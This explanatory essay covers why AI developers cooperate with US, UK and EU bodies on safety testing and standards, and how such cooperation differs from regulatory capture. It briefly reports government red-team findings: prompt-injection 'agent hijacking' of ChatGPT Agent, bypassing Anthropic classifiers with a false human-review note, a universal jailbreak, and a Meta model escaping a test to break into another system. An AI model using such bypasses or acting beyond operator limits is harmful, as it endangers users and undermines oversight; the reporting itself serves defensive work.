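# Why AI companies work with governments on safety standards and national security, and how that cooperation differs from capture

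## What do AI companies and governments do together?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have worked with governments on safety and national security. They let government scientists test new systems before public release, help write safety standards, exchange warnings about cyberattacks with security agencies, and sell their products to ministries and armed forces. Federal law requires hardly any of this in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, but European Union law requires some of it.

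### Frontier developers and their unreleased models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text and other data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In 2023 the White House called the weights the most essential part of an AI system.

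Before release, a model's weights sit on servers that the company owns or rents, and outsiders cannot access them. A car-safety agency can buy a car and crash it, but an AI agency cannot buy access to a model until the company opens it to customers. Even then, the agency gets a version with safeguards, which make the model refuse dangerous requests or let the company block them. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs a version without those refusals, because a determined attacker may find a way around them. Usually only the developer can supply that version. Open-weight models are an exception once their developers publish the weights.

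The developer also knows how training went, what it found in its own tests and which problems it has not solved. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated company knows much more about its product than the regulator does. But governments have some knowledge and resources that companies lack. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI listed classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the things that no private company can replicate. OpenAI was arguing for a federal role that it wanted, but the point holds regardless, because a company cannot check whether its model has worked out a secret weapon design if its staff may not see the design.

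### The public bodies and their powers

The American testing centre has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it signed its current testing agreements under that name. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, when the president told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

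CAISI cannot compel a company to do anything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing and joint research. After the centre was renamed in 2025, its tasks included helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. The centre had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without a statute, a commerce secretary can rename the centre and rewrite its tasks, as happened in 2025. It is also small. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety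 are reporting* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has more money but no more legal power, and it too can examine unreleased models only with developers' consent. The two centres have worked together from early on. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, when the American centre signed its first testing agreements, it planned to collaborate closely with the British one in giving the companies feedback on safety.

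The EU AI Office is a different kind of body because it enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since August 2026. They apply to any company that puts models on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. However, the act does not require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing such models.

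The US National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence service that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has no general authority to regulate AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the NSA's director one task, deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of hacking ability. Designated models become eligible for a voluntary scheme of government access. The designation does not allow the NSA to enter a company's premises, seize a model or stop a release.

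### Four kinds of cooperation

The first kind of cooperation is giving governments access to models for testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. That figure doesn't show how often a test changed a model or delayed its release.

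Companies and governments also work together on standards. A safety standard is a written, shared description of how a developer should test, secure or monitor its models. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks, published ten practices for handling "control incidents" during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explained that in a control incident, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Government staff wrote the practices, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* noted that members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on them. The consortium includes companies, universities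 and other organisations, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it has about 280 members.

A third kind of cooperation is sharing security information. The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Its job is to find and confirm software weaknesses, keep different organisations' scans of the same systems from conflicting, and decide which repairs should go out first. The arrangement makes sense for both sides because AI models can find such weaknesses quickly, while banks, hospitals and utilities run the software that needs the repairs.

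Finally, companies sell services to government. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI tools in national security work. As a customer, the government may want a safe product, but it also wants a useful one delivered soon and on its own terms.

A company can have all of these relationships with one government at the same time. OpenAI, for instance, has had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department since 2024 and holds one of the Defense Department contracts. The officials who test its models therefore work for the same government that plans to use them, and the company negotiates with both departments.

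### Agreement, contract, standard and law

These dealings rest on four kinds of document, which differ in who can enforce them. A voluntary agreement is a company's commitment to a government that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. The first American testing agreements were voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as legally non-binding memoranda. If a company stops cooperating, officials can complain in public, withhold what they offer in return, or ask the legislature for a law. The one legal risk is that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, may pursue a company for deception if it falsely tells customers that it keeps a commitment.

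In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments to the White House about how they would develop AI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. In the version the White House published for the second group, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. In even looser terms, they promised to study harms to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The published text set no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model,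 and it named no inspector. The Biden administration called the commitments a bridge to government action, but by autumn 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models.

A contract for AI services binds both the government and the company. The government can refuse to pay for work that falls short, end the contract or claim damages, and the company can sue the government. Members of the public normally can do none of this, even when the contract concerns their safety, and they often cannot read the terms. A safety promise in a contract is therefore easier to enforce than one in a voluntary agreement, but the government can also give it up in negotiations.

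A standard becomes enforceable when a law requires it, a contract includes it, or a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care. The October 2026 incident practices cover both mandatory and voluntary reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies remind developers to meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then invite them to share details of control incidents with CAISI and the NSA. A developer may break the law by ignoring the reminder, but not by declining the invitation.

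A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it, and regulators, prosecutors or courts can impose penalties. The EU's AI Act is the broadest example. In the United States, such laws on frontier models come from the states. The law firm Pillsbury compared those passed by California and New York with the voluntary federal scheme of June 2026. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

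An executive order, unlike a statute, is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds those agencies, but it can create duties for private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. The June 2026 order did not try to create such duties, and one clause states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing them.

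### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: seven companies gave the White House their voluntary commitments.
- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US testing agreements, which provided for government access to major new models before and after release.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
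- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated theirs, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed the executive order on covered frontier models. The White House had finalised the voluntary scheme by 4 August, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported.
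- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is not a law and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

The Biden and Trump administrations both relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies, despite their very different views of regulation. Biden's officials presented voluntary commitments as a step towards binding rules. In his June 2026 order, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and set up voluntary testing. The stated purpose also shifted from broad safety concerns, which in 2023 included bias and privacy, towards national security and, in particular, hacking.

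### Capture and state control

This kind of cooperation can fail in two opposite ways. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. State control occurs when a government uses threats, dependence or ownership to direct a company's decisions beyond what general and reviewable law requires.

In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would now influence the centre's decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that it might soften or bury its findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond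 to ABC News' specific questions about the centre.

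## Why do companies cooperate when they could refuse?

In the United States and Britain, a frontier developer is free to refuse to show government testers an unreleased model. If it agrees, its secrets could leak and its engineers have less time to work on products. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on two OpenAI products in 2025, OpenAI gave the testers unpublished prototypes of those safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI staff also built special test versions and met the testers about once a week, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The American scheme of June 2026 can also take time, since it invites developers to give officials up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners receive it, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

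Companies have several reasons to accept these costs. Some are commercial and some are public-spirited, and most companies probably act on more than one.

### Expertise and protection

In public, developers mostly say that government testers know things they do not. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced the company's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, describes the necessary national security expertise as "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with.

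According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and a computer on a customer's behalf. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

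Anthropic had a similar experience with its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Government testers got past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a "universal jailbreak", a method of defeating safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. A patch would have stopped only that attack, so Anthropic redesigned its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the testers' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how).

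Skilled private testers might have found some of these weaknesses too. Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI since November 2023, but it also brings in firms such as Apollo Research and Dreadnode, according to the company's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The argument from expertise is much stronger where secrecy laws keep the knowledge inside government. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the government supplied the knowledge of the subject and the company supplied the technical skill. No private contractor could have replaced the NNSA without access to the same secrets. The CAISI agreements of May 2026 also allow testing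 in classified settings, according to NIST.

Governments can also help protect developers from foreign intelligence services. A service that stole a model's weights would get the product of an enormous investment for a small fraction of what it cost. The company can monitor its own network, but an intelligence agency may detect an attack being prepared elsewhere. NIST has said that CAISI assembled specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to protect American AI innovations, and that these specialists had already helped developers for a year.

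The threat from foreign states is real, although the best-known case involved misuse, not theft. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic described the incident in its IPO prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. There is less evidence that fear of spies drives companies to cooperate. In their posts of September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic discuss attacks on users and misuse by customers but don't mention stolen weights. This omission proves little, because a company is unlikely to publicize doubts about its own security.

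### Blame and public trust

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the public internet during a test of its hacking ability and broken into another organisation's system. Two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had contained and monitored the model, and how it had decided to reduce safeguards for the test. A developer facing such questions is better placed if government experts have examined its model, because it can tell legislators that it sought an outside check and tell a court that it took reasonable care. But a voluntary agreement cannot give it immunity, and a record of ignored warnings would make its position worse.

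Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that cannot insure against such an incident has to make it less likely.

The legal risk may also grow. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* described a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers liable for harm their systems cause by doing things that would be unlawful for a person. The bill is only a draft and the president could veto it, but a company's lawyers have to plan for lawsuits several years ahead. They also have good reason not to say that the company cooperates to reduce its legal risk, so the evidence for this motive is the company's exposure to lawsuits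 rather than its statements.

Companies are far more open about wanting public trust. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) cited a poll for the public relations firm Edelman in which 32% of Americans were confident about AI and 17% wanted to see more of it in everyday life. Most customers cannot judge whether a model is safe, but a government test can give them an outside judgment to rely on. Microsoft said it wanted to build "public trust and confidence", and OpenAI listed greater AI adoption among the results of its work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* made a similar case for the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found. Appia is to write specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether a system meets a standard.

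Customers usually see only the announcement of a test. A company could therefore get much of the benefit to its reputation from a shallow test, as long as nobody found out it was shallow. Refusing also becomes more embarrassing as other companies sign testing agreements. In June 2026, Meta was the only large American developer that had not signed one. Its spokesman, Francis Brennan, said that Meta shared the goal of "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to sign soon.

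### Rules that bind rivals too

A careful developer can lose business to a careless one. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures like its own. A company that fears such rivals has a selfish reason to want rules, including rules against things it would otherwise do itself.

In a simple example, two developers each have a new model and must choose whether to test it thoroughly or rush it out. Each outcome has a score that reflects everything a developer cares about, such as profit, reputation and the risk of an accident. Each developer scores 8 if both test and 5 if both rush. If only one tests, its rival takes the customers, so the one that tests scores 2 and the rival scores 10. The table shows one developer's scores, and the same scores apply to its rival.

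| What the rival does | Developer tests | Developer rushes | Developer rushes and pays a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Rushes | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Without a penalty, a developer does better by rushing whether its rival tests (10 against 8) or rushes (5 against 2). Both therefore rush and get 5, although each would prefer the 8 it would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

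Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 4 for rushing. If its rival tests, a developer now gets 6 from rushing and 8 from testing. If its rival rushes, the developer gets 1 from rushing and 2 from testing. Testing is better in both cases, so both developers test and neither incurs the penalty. The law raises each developer's result from 5 to 8, so even a developer that cared only about its own results would support it.

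The example assumes that inspectors catch every developer that rushes. Rushing gains a developer 2 when its rival tests and 3 when its rival rushes, so the expected penalty must be more than 3 to make testing better in both cases. With a penalty of 4, inspectors would have to catch rushing more than three-quarters of the time. If they caught it half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 6. Rushing is hard to detect in this industry because the developer knows far more than the inspector about how it tested.

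Foreign rivals cause a different problem. Suppose the second developer is in a country where the penalty does not apply. It rushes, because it does better by rushing whatever its competitor does. The developer at home gets 2 if it tests and 1 if it rushes, so it tests, while its foreign rival gets 10. Without the law, each would have gotten 5. This is why American companies that ask for rules at home often ask for international ones as well.

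The example also does not show the harm from a penalty set too high. In the example, a penalty of 40 works as well as one of 4 because nobody incurs it. Real inspectors make mistakes, and it is hard to draw a clear line between thorough testing and rushing. Under a ruinous penalty, developers might hold back useful models or keep testing long after they had stopped learning anything, and a small company might give up altogether. The example also leaves out the public's gains and losses and treats each release as a single decision. Real developers deal with each other again with every new model, and the threat of retaliation might keep some joint testing going without a law.

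Companies talk and act as if they face this kind of choice. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protection at all companies developing the most capable systems (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Anthropic has offered to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. But it would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus. Hosting evaluators puts a company at relatively little disadvantage even if its rivals refuse to do the same, while a company that slows down alone could lose the market. Common rules can also hurt smaller competitors, which gives large companies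 a less admirable reason to support them.

### Forestalling law

Voluntary measures can make a stricter law less likely. Legislators have little time, and a voluntary scheme that appears to work gives them a reason to spend it on other issues. Companies can also point to the scheme as an example when they argue about what a law should contain.

Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that companies were lobbying Congress harder about the growing number of state AI laws barely a day after President Trump signed the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing. They hoped the order would help their case. Many in the industry had long wanted federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

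OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Congress that week asking for mandatory government review of models, which went further than Trump's voluntary order. Lehane praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois and urged other states to copy three elements from them: published safety frameworks, reporting of serious incidents and independent audits. He also warned against a "patchwork" of different laws and said that states should leave national security testing to federal experts. OpenAI seems to want a law, provided that it is a single national one on roughly these lines, though a mild national law could still prevent a strict state one.

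Other companies may have hoped mainly to gain time. Shortly before the November elections, newmoney's *Τραμπ* ("Trump"), a Greek business report, described an informal bargain in which AI companies got light regulation and the president got economic growth and the support of powerful billionaires. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said in the report that companies had expected to use the time to demonstrate AI's benefits and win over the public. He thought this plainly had not worked.

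The election made federal preemption of state laws much less likely. According to National Law Review, Democratic proposals generally set a federal minimum and let states go further. Cooperating with the Trump administration therefore gives companies less protection from state laws than it did in June.

### Sales and goodwill

Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that when xAI won its Defense Department contract in July 2025, it said every federal department, agency or office could now buy its products. Cooperation on testing may reassure such customers, and it keeps a company in regular contact with officials. Yet government sales alone are too small to explain why the largest developers cooperate. Anthropic told investors that government contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views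 of its AI could affect business*.

Anthropic had learned how much damage a government can do to a company's other business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for all its customers. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned that something similar could happen again. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a company deciding whether to admit CAISI's testers is dealing with the department that can also stop its exports, and it can notice that connection even if officials never mention it.

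Developers also need chips, electricity, land and building permits for their data centres, the warehouses of computers on which they train and run models. The day after his second inauguration, Trump appeared with Altman to announce a $500 billion investment. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Smith (2025) described the White House as backing the largest AI companies with the full weight of the state and working to block restraints on them. A company that refused a government test would put this support at risk.

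OpenAI argued in a paper on security that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI, and listed maintaining "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" as one aim. Companies have also sought goodwill in cruder ways. Meta gave millions of dollars towards the new White House ballroom, according to newmoney.

### Concern about the technology

Some of the people who run these companies may be afraid of what they are building. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared the concern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan noted. Someone who believes that has a reason to let government scientists look for dangers.

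Anthropic's legal form gives its directors room to act on such beliefs. It is a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how to strike that balance, so the duty clearly allows them to give up profit but less clearly requires it.

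Readers have reasons to discount the warnings. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors who have read a warning find it harder to sue. Saying that a product might threaten humanity also makes it sound powerful. Mowshowitz, however, thought that Anthropic had understated both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company to investors. He also read the filing as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, which Anthropic considers necessary to keep up with its rivals. The two-developer example shows how a company can fear the technology and still be determined to build it first.

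### Which conduct would separate the motives?

A single agreement can serve all these purposes. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* covers research with UK AISI on emerging security risks and work on scientific data for fields such as fusion energy. Google DeepMind may care about both. In any large company, a safety researcher may support testing because a model worries her, a lawyer because it will look good in court, and a sales director because ministries like it. Their joint decision may therefore have no single true motive.

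A company's conduct is better evidence of why it cooperates than its public statements are, particularly when it gives up something that a purely commercial motive would not justify. A company would publish nearly the same announcement whichever motive was strongest, and it would not say that it hoped to avoid a law. However, outsiders rarely see the full results of a test or learn what the company gave up because of them.

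Such conduct includes accepting costs that bring no sales. Fixing ChatGPT Agent does not qualify, since it gave OpenAI's customers a better product. Anthropic came closer when it promised, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with competitors. It planned to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Giving away a safeguard earns nothing directly, although a disaster at a rival would hurt Anthropic's reputation too. A company would provide much stronger evidence if it delayed a valuable model because of a government finding that no customer would ever have heard about.

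OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, which binds them too and requires independent audits. Their support suggests that they don't oppose all regulation, but it fits a wish to bind rivals just as well as it fits concern about safety, and OpenAI openly hopes that such laws will become the model for a national one. A company's motives would be better shown by whether it supported a rule that burdened it more than its competitors, or one that left the states free to go further.

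The new Congress may provide that test. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Trahan's liability draft would leave state laws in place. A company that mainly wanted to escape state laws would have little reason to support a federal bill that kept them, whereas a company that wanted audits for their own sake would support them even if state laws remained.

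The most revealing case so far is Anthropic, which kept cooperating after it lost the government's favour. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses. Three months later The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* still listed Anthropic among the five developers giving CAISI access, and NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships. A company that submitted to tests only to win federal contracts would have had little reason to continue. Anthropic may still have hoped to repair the relationship, and the export restrictions of June showed how much a worse one could hurt it. Its conduct is therefore strong evidence against sales as the main motive, but much weaker evidence against a desire for the government's goodwill.

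AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reports that in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all asked for more government oversight. Trump was dismissing attempts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", so they were not telling him what he wanted to hear. They may have been speaking to the Democrats who hoped to win Congress that autumn, or to a public alarmed by recent accidents. Asking for oversight also burdens a company far less than submitting to it.

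## What counts as regulatory capture, and how would one prove it?

Whether a company has captured its regulator depends on what happened to the rules and who brought it about, so the company's reasons for cooperating are not enough to establish capture or rule it out. A company may seek weaker rules and fail to get them, or mean no harm and still end up with rules that suit it too well. Scholars have studied capture since the 1950s and still disagree about how common it is and how much evidence an accusation of capture requires.

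### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He was attacking the common belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

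Stigler started from the state's power to force people to do things, which companies lack. An industry may want the state to use that power in four ways: to pay it a subsidy, to keep out new competitors, to hold back rival products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or to fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

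Stigler argued that voters tolerate such policies because each of them loses little. He estimated that American oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 for each of about 200 million Americans, too little to give most people a reason to study oil policy. The refining companies had far more at stake, and they could offer a political party the votes and resources Stigler thought it needed.

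Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Across the 48 states, limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks and where longer rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. However, limits were also higher where roads were better, as one would expect if legislators worried about road damage, so Stigler's figures fit a mixture of private and public interests.

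Stigler got weaker results when he tested licensing laws, which protect a profession from newcomers. He expected large and urban professions to win these laws earlier than others, but he admitted that his results for 11 professions, from barbers to lawyers, were not robust.

The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* lists the words "as a rule" first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article because they overstate his claim. According to ProMarket, Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's ideas, readily admits that the theory also has no role for public-interest groups such as Greenpeace.

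Peltzman takes a milder view, that a rule can protect the public and still favour large companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established firm can afford it far more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. Similarly, compulsory audits of AI models could prevent accidents and also burden a start-up more than OpenAI. OpenAI's advantage would be a drawback of the rule, but it would not show that OpenAI had captured the regulator.

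Stigler argued in a later note that researchers should deduce the true purpose of a policy from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll saw the flaw in this method. Every regulation makes somebody better off, so researchers who look for a beneficiary will find one.

### What the word covers

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the research that followed Stigler and describes two senses of capture. In the broad sense, special interests influence state intervention of any kind, including taxes and foreign policy. In the narrow sense, regulated companies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them.

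The narrow sense of capture applies much better to the EU AI Office, which enforces a law, than to CAISI, which has little regulatory power for a company to capture. Most of the places to look for capture in the United States, such as Congress, the White House and the committees that draft voluntary standards, fall only under the broad sense.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) give a careful definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say that capture occurs when an industry intentionally and repeatedly moves its regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests. This covers both laws and agency decisions, but excludes a single bad decision, an official's honest mistake and a coincidence that benefits the industry.

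They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture by asking whether the public would be better off with no regulation at all. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula. If a rule's benefit to the public is B, its cost is K, and the loss from industry influence is C, the public is left with B − K − C. In the simplest case, capture is weak if the result is above zero and strong if it is below.

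Suppose a rule gives the public a net gain of 6. Capture is weak if industry influence reduces that gain to 4, and strong if it turns the gain into a loss of 1. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish the rule or replace the agency, whereas a weakly captured rule is worth keeping and repairing. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. "Weak" describes the harm to the public, not the amount of influence, so an agency that did everything an industry asked would still be weakly captured if the public gained on net from its work.

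Captured regulation can be too strict or too lax. Stigler worried about rules that keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss widen the term to include "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or gets an agency to stop enforcing them, and they think this has probably become the more common kind. Their possible examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal agencies decided that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, concluded instead that "capture" had lost its meaning now that companies mostly try to weaken regulation rather than control it.

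An AI company could benefit from either strict or mild rules. A licence that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to obtain would protect the largest developers from new rivals. A mild national law that overrode strict state laws would reduce their costs. Either measure might also have an honest justification, so one cannot tell from the type of rule alone whether capture occurred.

### The three-step proof

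Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State an account of the public interest that others can contest and that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the move, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

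Suppose a draft standard told AI developers to report serious incidents within three days, and the final version gave them thirty. To prove capture, a critic would have to explain why fast reports serve the public and answer the objection that hasty reports are often wrong. She would also have to show that the change left the public worse off, for instance because other developers learned of dangers too late. Finally, she would need evidence that developers had pressed for thirty days and that officials had given way to them. If officials had changed the deadline because their own engineers found three days unworkable, it would not be capture, even if developers welcomed the change.

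Contact between officials and companies is therefore very weak evidence of capture, since pre-release testing requires it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, in a chapter of the same book, shows that when a subject is complex, regulators pursuing the public interest may still seem to favour industry because they need its specialised information. The result may even be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

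To prove capture, a critic has to show that a company moved an agency away from the public interest, not just that it influenced the agency. A company that persuades an agency to drop a useless test has influenced policy, and the public is better off for it. So the critic has to say what the public interest is before counting the company's successes as evidence of capture.

Agreement between a regulator and an industry is weaker evidence still. For example, in 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars often blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain from less competition. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record, they found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept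 costs down and protected reception quality.

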